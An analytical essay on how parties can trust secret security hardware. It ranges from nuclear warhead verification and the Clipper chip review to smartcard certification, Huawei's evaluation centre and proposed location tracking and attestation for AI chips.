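With ten units and a perfect inspector, the host does best by doctoring one, which succeeds one time in ten. If d is only 0.1, he can doctor all ten and succeed 39 percent of the time. If the inspector cannot detect the change at all, the host can doctor every unit and always succeed, however many the inspector destroys. Random selection therefore works well for large, simple parts but poorly for chips that nobody can fully examine.

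The host can use the same method to guard against a doctored device from the inspector. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspector provide n copies, that the host destroy all but two, and that the parties use those two interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or 1 in 45 for ten copies, which is the chance that two doctored copies would both survive. If the inspector had doctored only one, its chance of surviving would be 2/n, or 1 in 5 for ten copies, and one leaking device could be enough to reveal a secret.

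### Comparing warheads without seeing either

A different approach is to make sure that the equipment never receives the secret. In a zero-knowledge proof, one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in 2014 to do this with warheads and neutrons. Suppose a genuine warhead would let n neutrons reach a certain detector. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads that detector with N − n counts, where N is a number both sides know. After the measurement the detector reads

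(N − n) + n = N

Every detector behind a genuine warhead shows the same total, apart from random noise, so the inspector sees a blank pattern. A fake that lets through a different number of particles changes the totals, and the pattern is no longer blank.

The host might load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes, so the inspector randomly chooses which set of loaded detectors goes behind the warhead under test and which goes behind a trusted reference warhead. A host who has prepared one set for a fake has an even chance of escaping detection in each round, and about one chance in a thousand of escaping it through ten rounds.

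Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later tested the idea in an experiment. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, credit that work with the highest level of information security. But they note that fast neutrons interact similarly with different isotopes, so a host might pass off reactor-grade plutonium as weapon-grade.

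Their own method uses slower neutrons, which distinguish isotopes well, and a filter that the host makes and the inspector may not examine. At any given energy, the detector measures the product of two fractions:

measured fraction = fraction the filter lets through × fraction the warhead lets through

The inspector does not know how much the filter blocks, so he cannot work out how much the warhead blocks. But if the filter stays in place while the host swaps the reference warhead for the candidate, equal readings mean that both warheads let through the same fraction. The method reveals slightly more information than an ideal one would, because the inspector learns that the warhead lets through at least the measured fraction.

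Engel and Danagoulian had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum and tungsten. Their reference cylinder had about nine parts molybdenum to one part tungsten. Measurements lasting about five minutes detected cylinders with the wrong proportions. A box with the same thickness of each metal as the cylinder looked identical from the front, but its readings differed when they turned both objects by 45 or 90 degrees. Identical copies of the cylinder passed at every angle. The host would provide a new filter for each angle, because an inspector who compared several angles through one filter might work out the object's shape.

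Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, examined a related X-ray method in which each measurement produces a single number. From 1,030 simulated readings with 1 percent noise, they reconstructed simple spheres with up to three layers. Their calculation left out the secret filter and assumed that the object was symmetrical with a known center, so it does not show that the complete method can be defeated. But it means that the parties must limit how many measurements an inspector takes, since about a thousand readings that are harmless individually can be combined into a picture of the object.

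Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that combines deep learning with an interactive zero-knowledge protocol. Their own method puts a uranium filter of undisclosed thickness in front of the object, so that a fault in their circuit would not by itself expose the object's design.

All of these comparisons depend on the reference warhead being genuine, because if it is a fake, matching fakes will pass. Engel and Danagoulian would have inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base, pick a weapon at random and accompany it to the laboratory. This is sensible because a government that kept dummies on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent. Somebody would then have to remove the plutonium core for their measurement, since the surrounding explosive blocks most of the slower neutrons.

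The trials have shown that the measurements can work when everyone involved wants them to, but no government has yet relied on any of this equipment in a treaty. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state.

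### A foreign device inside the weapon

Inspection equipment stays outside the warhead, and the host can lock it away afterwards, so it is much easier to accept than a rival's device inside the warhead. *Arms Control Opportunities for Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command* (Forden, 2019), a Sandia report, nevertheless proposes such a device. It relies on circuits with tiny manufacturing differences, which give each circuit a unique and repeatable set of responses to input signals. Inspectors would record some of these signals and responses when the owner assembled the warhead, and could later identify the warhead by sending some of the same signals again. The circuit would break after a fixed number of signals, so that the owner could not learn enough responses to build a copy.

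Because the check is quick, inspectors could examine many more warheads. Forden calculates that if they authenticated 50 out of 1,550 and found no fakes, they could be 95 percent confident that the owner had diverted no more than 89. The same kind of circuit could also generate the key that a weapon needs to decode a launch order. One circuit could in theory do both jobs, but Forden uses separate devices to keep the launch key from the treaty partner. The two devices would still share the weapon's internal communications, so an owner might fear that the inspectors' device could interfere with a launch order.

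In November 2007, David Sanger and William Broad of the New York Times reported that Pakistan had a similar fear, suspecting that American technology in its warheads might contain a "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the weapons off. They also reported that the Bush administration had debated sharing PAL technology with Pakistan after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but decided against it because of legal restrictions.

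The report relied on current and former American officials, so it is better evidence of what they believed about Pakistan's fears than of what Pakistani officers thought. But the suspicion was reasonable, because some American weapons do have a command that disables them, and Pakistan could not have ruled out a hidden version without examining the lock in detail. That would have required the United States to show Pakistan how its locks worked, or to let Pakistani engineers dismantle a random selection, which would have revealed much the same thing.

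According to the same report, the United States instead spent almost $100 million on other help for Pakistan, including training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistan could accept all of this without putting an American component in a warhead.

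## Outside reviews of secret civilian security hardware

Unlike treaty inspectors, most buyers of security hardware can't insist on taking a copy of the equipment apart. If the maker or a government keeps the design secret, buyers have to rely on someone else's confidential review, much like those the nuclear weapons panels carried out. In some civilian cases, though, outsiders later obtained the product or its design and found out how good the review had been.

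### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, President Clinton announced a plan for encrypting telephone calls and data that would still let the police listen in with legal authorization. The plan depended on a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper, which used Skipjack, a cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and kept secret. Each chip had its own secret key, and two agencies would each keep one part of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip would transmit a "law enforcement access field", which contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police who intercepted the field could get the two parts from the agencies and decrypt the call. This arrangement is called key escrow.

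The President promised that respected experts from outside the government would examine the cipher and report publicly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited eleven, who had to obtain security clearances. Six declined. The other five published their findings in July in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). Ernest Brickell came from Sandia and David Maher from AT&T, where he was already working on a telephone security device that used the chip.

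The panel met for three days in June and three in July, and its members did some work individually in between. Skipjack's designer explained the cipher to them in full, and NSA staff helped run their tests on the agency's computer. The panel acknowledged that it lacked the time for an evaluation on the scale of the NSA's, so it mostly reviewed how the agency had designed and evaluated the cipher.

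The NSA's evaluation resembled Sandia's blackhatting on a larger scale. Dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack, many for at least a year, and the agency had included less experienced evaluators who were "untainted by past approaches". But the panel knew this only because the NSA had told them. The members' own checks included tests of whether Skipjack's output looked random, which a cipher with a deliberate trapdoor could also pass. Their comparison of Skipjack with the ciphers that protected government secrets was probably better evidence, because the NSA had a strong reason to make those ciphers secure.

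The panel reached three conclusions. The first concerned an attacker who simply tries every key. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, 24 more than those of DES, the public standard of the time, so there were 2^24 times as many to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993 after

24 × 1.5 = 36 years

or in 2029. The second conclusion was that there was no significant risk of a shortcut. According to the third, Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping it secret, which outsiders could check if the NSA ever published it.

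The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, after the government had given up on Clipper. Within a year, the cryptographers Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir published an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 steps. The attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, and it did not work on the full cipher. The panel had given the right answer, but the safety margin was much thinner than "no significant risk" suggested. The NSA may have known exactly how many steps the cipher needed, or it may have been lucky.

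### The question the panel put off

Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, asked what stopped people from using Skipjack while sending the police a useless access field. The question did not require knowing the cipher. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA gave him sample cards containing a later chip from the same family and agreed to let him publish what he found.

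The access field had 128 bits, made up of a 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit encrypted key for the call and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip did not know the sender's serial number or secret key, so the checksum was the only part it could verify. A random string would pass with a probability of

2^−16 = 1/65,536

A user could have a chip test one string after another until the chip accepted one. Other chips would then accept that string too, but the police could not use it to recover the key. Blaze called this search "a very low barrier even in 1993". He circulated a paper describing the flaw in April 1994 and published it as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze 1994).

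Simmons had used the same probability, 1 in 65,536, in his example of a forged seismic message. A forger on Soviet soil would have had to send each guess to the Americans, who would have noticed the failures, so sixteen bits might be enough in that case. They offer little protection against the owner of the equipment. A Clipper user could guess in private and would have had about a 63 percent chance of success after 65,536 random guesses.

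NSA staff had briefed the five reviewers on the access field, and the reviewers wrote that the security of the communications depended on the whole system. But officials were still designing parts of the escrow system, so the panel left the broader questions for a final report. In their interim report, they also wrote that Skipjack had to remain secret partly to keep people from building devices that used it without a proper access field. Blaze used a genuine chip to run Skipjack without a proper access field, and he did not need to learn how the algorithm worked.

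The favorable report therefore addressed callers' main concern, whether an eavesdropper could break the cipher. The police needed to know whether the chip would enforce the escrow rule on a user who wanted to evade it, and the report did not address that. Anyone who heard only that five outside experts had found no significant risk could easily have assumed they meant the whole chip.

In June 1994 NIST (1994) replied that the government had met its "basic design objective" of giving users secure communications while still allowing lawful wiretaps. It also stressed that using the chips was voluntary. This is a fair point about ordinary users, who had no reason to tamper with the access field, and criminals could have avoided Clipper altogether. But the check on the field was there to stop people who did want to tamper with it. Frankel and Yung, who were also outsiders, describe further attacks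 on Clipper in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*. Yair Frankel worked at Sandia.

Blaze had the hardware and, unlike the nuclear blackhats, could publish. He still needed his managers' support, because AT&T was the only company that ever sold a full product based on the escrow system. Some executives could not understand why he would publish, but the managers of Bell Laboratories defended him. Sandia, by contrast, had recalled the copies of Tom Brumleve's critical paper in 1967.

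Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end but that key escrow would have failed anyway. A central collection of keys would have been an attractive target, and the scheme required special hardware when software could encrypt almost for free. Distrust of the panel therefore does not explain the failure, but a correct report from respected experts did not persuade many people to buy the chip.

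### Certified smartcard chips

The Clipper review happened once, but reviewers have examined the chips in bank cards, passports and security keys for decades under an international scheme called the Common Criteria. Independent, accredited laboratories test the chips, and public bodies in the participating countries issue the certificates. The manufacturer usually pays, and it gives the laboratory confidential access to the design. The public gets the certificate and a summary.

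The laboratory scores each attack it can devise, assigning points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, samples and equipment an attacker would need. For smartcards, it scores discovering an attack separately from repeating it. A product reaches the highest level, AVA_VAN.5, if the laboratory finds no workable attack within reach of an attacker with "high" potential. The score covers only the attacks the laboratory thinks of. Testers do have an agreed description of the attacker, which Sandia lacked in 1963, and a buyer can compare two certificates because both laboratories used the same scale.

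*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a flaw that the laboratories had missed. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a small French company that tests such chips, found it in the cryptographic software of Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. To sign a message, the chip uses a new secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the permanent key. One step of the calculation took slightly longer for some numbers than for others. Infineon's engineers had tried to hide this difference by masking the secret number with a random value, but the value was too short. Roche recovered the key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions during the calculation.

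He did not have Infineon's source code, so he worked out how the software behaved by studying a programmable smartcard with a similar chip. He then demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a widely used key for logging in to websites. The project took two years, with long pauses, and NinjaLab closed it at one point. He estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and had gone through about 80 certification evaluations.

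If those had been 80 independent searches, each with a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw, the probability that every one missed it would have been

0.95^80 ≈ 0.017

or less than one chance in 50. For an even chance that all 80 would miss it, each search's chance of finding it would have to be below 1 percent. It is more likely that the evaluations were not independent. In Roche's list of certificates, a single version of the elliptic-curve software, 1.02.013, appears under four different certificate numbers, and an evaluator who sees that earlier laboratories have approved a piece of software has less reason to start again from nothing. Eighty certificates may therefore have provided not much more evidence than a handful would have.

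Roche cites two other weaknesses that independent researchers had found in evaluated chips, and in 2021 NinjaLab reported one in an older family of chips from NXP, another manufacturer. The Czech research group CRoCS reports in *Minerva* that it traced a leak in a smartcard to what it believed was a certified Atmel library. These cases don't give a failure rate, because researchers rarely publish papers about certified chips that resist attack. But they show that determined outsiders without the source code can find weaknesses that laboratories with access to it missed.

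Roche himself gives the main argument against alarm. An attacker must have the device in hand, open it, and repeat the measurement for every secret he wants to steal, which takes expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill. Roche advises people to keep using their YubiKeys, because even a vulnerable key protects against fake websites, the usual danger to a login.

This is good advice for somebody with an email account, but it doesn't justify the certificate, because Roche notes that these chips are supposed to protect their secrets even when an adversary has physical access. The attacker needs only a few minutes with the device, and the equipment can fit in a backpack. The calculation afterwards takes between an hour and a day. An owner who wanted to extract a key from his own chip would already have the device, as would anyone trying to forge reports from an AI chip in his own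 data centre.

Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched to its own cryptographic software in May 2024, but nobody can update the keys it had already sold. Infineon developed a repair and offered NinjaLab a chip to test. NinjaLab declined because confirming the repair without the source code would have been hard, and it left the job to the certification laboratories. Confidential evaluation exists because an outsider may be able to prove that a flaw is present but needs the design to be confident that it is gone.

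Some products have since had to be recertified with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, recounts that in late 2024 a client asked the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack. The team could work from Roche's published report, whereas a laboratory that finds a chip sound does not publish enough for anyone to repeat its work.

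### Huawei's evaluation centre

Britain's arrangement with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is the closest civilian parallel to one state checking another's equipment. The two sides opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned it, but its staff held the British security clearance required of intelligence officers. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes a staff of 39, who produced 30 reports in 2020, 24 of them on individual products.

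As concessions, Huawei let people cleared by a foreign intelligence service examine its source code, and Britain accepted an evaluation centre that the supplier owned. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency, was supposed to choose freely which products the centre's staff examined. An oversight board began work in 2014, and by 2020 the head of the NCSC chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy. Each year, accountants from Ernst & Young checked whether the staff could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The board then published a verdict, which had no confidential annex in 2020 and 2021.

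The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* found that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". But the board's 2018 annual report offered "only limited assurance".

One reason was that the staff could not show that they had examined the software that British networks were running. The equipment runs a binary, the file that a compiler produces from the source code. With a repeatable build process, which always produces the same binary from the same source code, the centre's staff could have compiled Huawei's code themselves and compared the result with the installed file. The NCSC wanted them to be able to do this routinely, according to the report as quoted by Commsrisk. If the two files differed, the cause might be a harmless side effect of the build process or a change that someone had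 made to the code after the review.

The effect on assurance is simple to calculate:

P(serious flaw in the network) = P(match) × P(flaw in the reviewed code) + P(no match) × P(flaw in unreviewed code)

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 60 percent chance that the installed software matches the reviewed code, and a 20 percent chance that unreviewed code contains a serious flaw. Even if the review removed every flaw from the code it covered, the network would still have an 8 percent chance (0.4 × 0.2) of containing a serious flaw, and better analysts could not lower it. A match would also not rule out a compiler back door like Ken Thompson's, which could be in both the installed software and the copy it was compared with.

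The board's other reason concerned third-party software. According to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, the NCSC found that Huawei did not adequately control security-critical components from other suppliers, and that some of these components would lose long-term support in 2020.

The board's findings did not improve much. In 2019 it reported further significant problems in Huawei's engineering but ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects, according to Li and Soo, in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state*. That conclusion covered only the defects the staff had found. Someone could still have hidden others, and careless code would have made a deliberate flaw easier to disguise as a mistake. The following year's report described a flaw of "national significance" and said the board had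 seen nothing to give it confidence in Huawei's plan for fixing the underlying problems, according to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2021 report recorded progress, in line with expectations, on matching binaries to source code, but found "no overall improvement" during 2020 towards the quality the NCSC expected.

The centre worked fairly well. The board called its analysts world-class and kept publishing criticism of Huawei, even though Huawei owned the centre and had an executive on the board. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe those criticisms. The favorable verdict of 2016 is harder to interpret. Huawei's build process may have deteriorated by 2018, but more likely the reviewers had learned more about a process that had never been good.

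The review was also not fully independent, because in 2020 a contractual matter restricted the NCSC's choice of products in practice, and the board felt it had to restate that this choice must be free. The review also depended on Huawei's products staying much the same. In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. This followed new American sanctions that had forced Huawei to look for other sources of chips, so the centre's staff would have had to examine hardware with an unfamiliar supply chain. Ten years of access had produced a detailed and believable account of the equipment's faults, but it had not created enough confidence to keep using the equipment.

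### Weaknesses that nobody would describe

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its researchers had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) points out that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovered keys. The AES result was harder to check, and although a computer-checked proof would help, an expert would still have to confirm that the theorem stated the right thing.

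On December 2, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai 2026) quotes the agency's statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The advisory gave no details, and the public got neither code nor a proof that month.

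The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms. His agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

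On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) identified themselves. Each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the new American post-quantum standards. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose.

How much Whitehouse's confirmation adds depends on what his agency did before he spoke. If British mathematicians had worked through the attack themselves, his confirmation was close to an independent test by people well able to spot a mistake. If the agency had relied on the American assessment, he was mostly repeating the same evidence. His public remarks are consistent with either. Britain is also a close intelligence partner of the United States, so a government that distrusted the United States would have little reason to find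 his confirmation reassuring.

Other evidence suggested that the discovery was real. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, said that his company had been briefed and that "it's a big deal", though he could not share the details. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their plans to replace their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. A company would be unlikely to rush such expensive work for publicity.

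The companies could also have offered proof without publishing a method. When Sandia factored a 69-digit number in 1984, anyone could multiply the factors to check the result. A company that can break a signature scheme can prove it by forging a signature for a test key that somebody else generated. But such a forgery would have revealed which algorithm was weak, and from that alone a rival laboratory would have known where to look. Secrecy was probably the right choice for a few months, while the owners of vulnerable systems replaced them.

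It also helps that the public had to take little on trust. Governments had already planned the move to post-quantum cryptography, and the NCSC kept its deadline for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030. An organization that doubted the announcement would have lost little by following the advice. Relying on a secret device that someone else calls sound is much riskier, because the user may not discover a mistake until an adversary has exploited it.

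In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended the testing by saying that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The algorithms they had found weaknesses in were used across the internet and had earned trust that way, but the weaknesses had been there from the beginning. Earlier attempts to break the algorithms had tested them only against the attackers of the time. When journalists asked Whitehouse who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA".

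## AI enforcement hardware and who could vouch for it

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and an American company, NVIDIA, designs many of the best ones. A government could therefore try to enforce a rule about AI through the chips. It might want to know which country a chip is in, or to stop anyone from connecting 50,000 of them for a training run that a treaty forbids. The chips' owner may have good reasons to evade the rule, and he keeps them in his own building for years.

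AI enforcement hardware means chips or attached devices that report on, limit or block AI computation according to a rule. Some of it is already on sale.

| Function | Purpose | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Show roughly where a chip is | In use, as software; Congress is close to requiring some kind of tracking |
| Attestation | Let a chip sign a statement about its identity and the software it runs | On sale in ordinary server processors and GPUs |
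| Usage limit | Slow or stop computation that breaks a rule or lacks a licence | Proposed for AI; NVIDIA once sold gaming GPUs that limited cryptocurrency mining |
| Remote disabling | Let somebody other than the owner turn a chip off | Proposed; NVIDIA denies that its chips allow it |
| Tamper-resistant enclosure | Detect or resist physical interference | In use for boxes that guard banks' keys; proposed for AI servers |

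A location check can rely on the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds,

distance ≤ 300 × t / 2 kilometers

A reply that reaches Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the request must have come from within 1,500 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can make his chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but he cannot make it seem closer unless he has copied the chip's secret key. With the key, a computer in Singapore can sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen. The location check therefore depends on how well the key is protected from the person who has the chip.

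Usage limits on chips have a discouraging history. In February 2021 NVIDIA released a gaming GPU, the RTX 3060, that roughly halved its speed when it detected mining for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA said users could not remove the limit because the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software that lets a computer use the chip) checked one another. The next month the company accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. An expert who had spent a year attacking those checks would not have predicted that mistake.

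### Congress and NVIDIA's location software

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. As of December 5, 2026, it was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 in March, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of its sponsor, Bill Huizenga. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century.

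The Chip Security Act might not put anything new inside a chip. It would require exporters to adopt security mechanisms, which could include on-site audits, location trackers or legal attestations (a company's signed promises, not cryptographic attestations), according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found no mandatory kill switch in a draft of the act. The draft prohibited features that could disable a chip "without due process" and put off more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. The promise of due process may reassure Chinese customers less than American ones, since the process would presumably be American.

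The bill would also require the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, to report to Congress on how well the mechanisms work, an effectiveness assessment in Sandia's terms. The Congressional Budget Office expects the whole act to require ten more employees at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million through 2031. They would write the regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports. The estimate does not mention anyone to attack the mechanisms. BIS could ask to borrow such people from the NSA or the weapons laboratories, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as already extremely constrained.

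The public argument has mostly been about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, later said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request for confirmation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points to working prototypes on NVIDIA's H100 chip. It also complains of a catch-22 in which the trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide before anyone may deploy it worldwide.

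The supporters are probably right that location reporting is feasible. But a prototype that reports its location when everyone cooperates does not show what happens when the owner tries to make it report a false one, and that is the only case for which Congress needs the law. The industry's strongest objection is that the technology is "untested". The missing test is an attack by skilled people, which would not require a global deployment.

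NVIDIA has meanwhile begun some tracking of its own. In December 2025 it announced an optional service for customers to install, now called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, when the service covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, NVIDIA announced that it would require it for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The service estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

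The service uses a small program on the customer's server to send readings to NVIDIA's cloud. It relies on NVIDIA's own attestation service and reference files to check that a GPU is genuine and runs the proper software, as the company explains in a technical post. Intel, a competitor, offers a service that checks its own processors and an attached NVIDIA GPU together. In one version, Intel examines the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. This makes sense because NVIDIA knows what its chips should report, but it means that a government checking whether an NVIDIA chip is working as it should must rely on NVIDIA's answer, possibly passed on by another company.

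A smuggler can also decline to install the program. The useful sign is then that a chip that reported from Malaysia last month has stopped reporting. But chips also stop reporting for innocent reasons. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips are off for repairs on a given day, 200 stolen ones would be hard to distinguish from those 1,000 until somebody visited the site. NVIDIA says it will continue such visits. They may well be the better evidence, since an inspector who reads serial numbers off the machines does not depend on what the machines transmit.

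### The H20 dispute

China's government objected to tracking long before any customer had to accept it. Fortune (2025) reported that on July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator worried that somebody abroad could track the chips or turn them off.

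The regulator gave little evidence for its concern. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it mentions "serious security issues" without describing one. It then cites American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Both points concern what NVIDIA could build or what Congress might demand, so neither is evidence about the H20 itself. Still, it was fair to ask, because a Chinese official who read the Chip Security Act in the summer of 2025 would have been negligent not to wonder about backdoors, much as Pakistani officers had reason to wonder about American locks.

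NVIDIA replied in August with a flat denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and says that product security requires rigorous internal testing and "independent validation", but it does not name anyone who had independently validated the H20 or say what they examined. It cites the Clipper chip as a warning, but stresses only the danger that government access poses to users. Matt Blaze found a flaw in Clipper that endangered the government, because it let users escape the rule the chip was supposed to enforce. Anyone who wants to build enforcement into a GPU should worry about both dangers.

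NVIDIA's denial proves little by itself, because a company with a hidden kill switch would also deny having one. The denial is more believable because NVIDIA would have lost much of its foreign business if it had been caught lying. But a government can order a company to keep a secret, and a Chinese official would have assumed that Washington might do so.

China could have proved its accusation by making an H20 shut down or transmit its location without its owner's consent, but the regulator published no such demonstration. This is some evidence that the regulator had found nothing, because a public demonstration would have embarrassed the United States and helped Chinese chipmakers. However, the regulator might have preferred to keep a real discovery secret.

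NVIDIA's task was much harder. It could have opened a centre like Huawei's in Banbury, where Chinese engineers could read the design and firmware, compile the firmware themselves, and compare the result with what the chips were running. It could also have let them pick chips at random from ordinary shipments and take them apart. Each step would have removed some grounds for suspicion, but would also have revealed much of NVIDIA's engineering to a country that was trying to build competing chips.

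Even that would not have settled the matter permanently. NVIDIA's GPUs accept new firmware signed by the company, so a chip that is harmless in July could start reporting its location after an update in August. The denial was about the chip as designed, but whoever controls the signing key can change what the chip does later. No inspection of the hardware can rule out a U.S. government order to sign such an update.

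Someone might also tamper with the server rather than the chip. In mid-August, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China, sometimes inside the servers. A team that spent months examining only the chips would have missed these trackers.

A cautious buyer could more simply have disconnected the machines. A chip in a data center with no outside connection cannot receive a shutdown command or send its position. Isolation does not protect against a timer, or a trigger hidden in the data a chip processes, and it is impractical for a company that rents computing over the internet. But it would have protected a military laboratory better than any certificate would.

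No evidence has settled the dispute, and trade policy has overtaken it. In August 2026 China let in the first H200s, a more powerful NVIDIA chip, under import licences granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). ByteDance and Tencent bought them. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Faisal reports that NVIDIA had stopped selling licensed H200s by December, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the previous quarter. One of the bills attached to the defense package would ban sales of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Commerce Department has also restricted the hardware Chinese companies may rent abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent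 Nvidia hardware* (2026).

China's restrictions do not establish that the H20 has a backdoor, nor do the H200 deliveries clear NVIDIA's chips of suspicion. A government that wanted to protect its own chipmakers would have restricted imports whether or not it believed in the backdoor, and one that badly needed computing power might have accepted a few suspicious chips. NVIDIA has since given its critics a better argument. In 2025 the company distinguished optional software under the user's control from hardware backdoors. When it first announced its fleet software that December, it again called the software optional and repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking. The software is now compulsory for many foreign cloud companies. A regulator who predicted in July 2025 that tracking was coming was therefore right, although the tracking is done in software and nothing suggests that it can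 turn a chip off.

### When the owner is the attacker

The location check and NVIDIA's integrity check both depend on a chip's secret key staying secret. Several academic teams showed in 2025 that an owner could defeat this secrecy on the server processors that much commercial attestation relies on. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere used physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines. They could then forge statements that passed verification. They also showed that a forger could make AI work on an NVIDIA GPU appear to have protection that it lacked. In *Battering RAM* (2025), researchers in Belgium and Britain broke protections on Intel and AMD processors with a device that cost about $50.

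Intel and AMD replied that their products were not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA said that physical controls around the servers could reduce the risk. These answers are reasonable for the products' intended customers. Someone who rents a server from a large cloud company worries about hackers and dishonest administrators, and can expect guards and cameras to keep strangers away from the machines.

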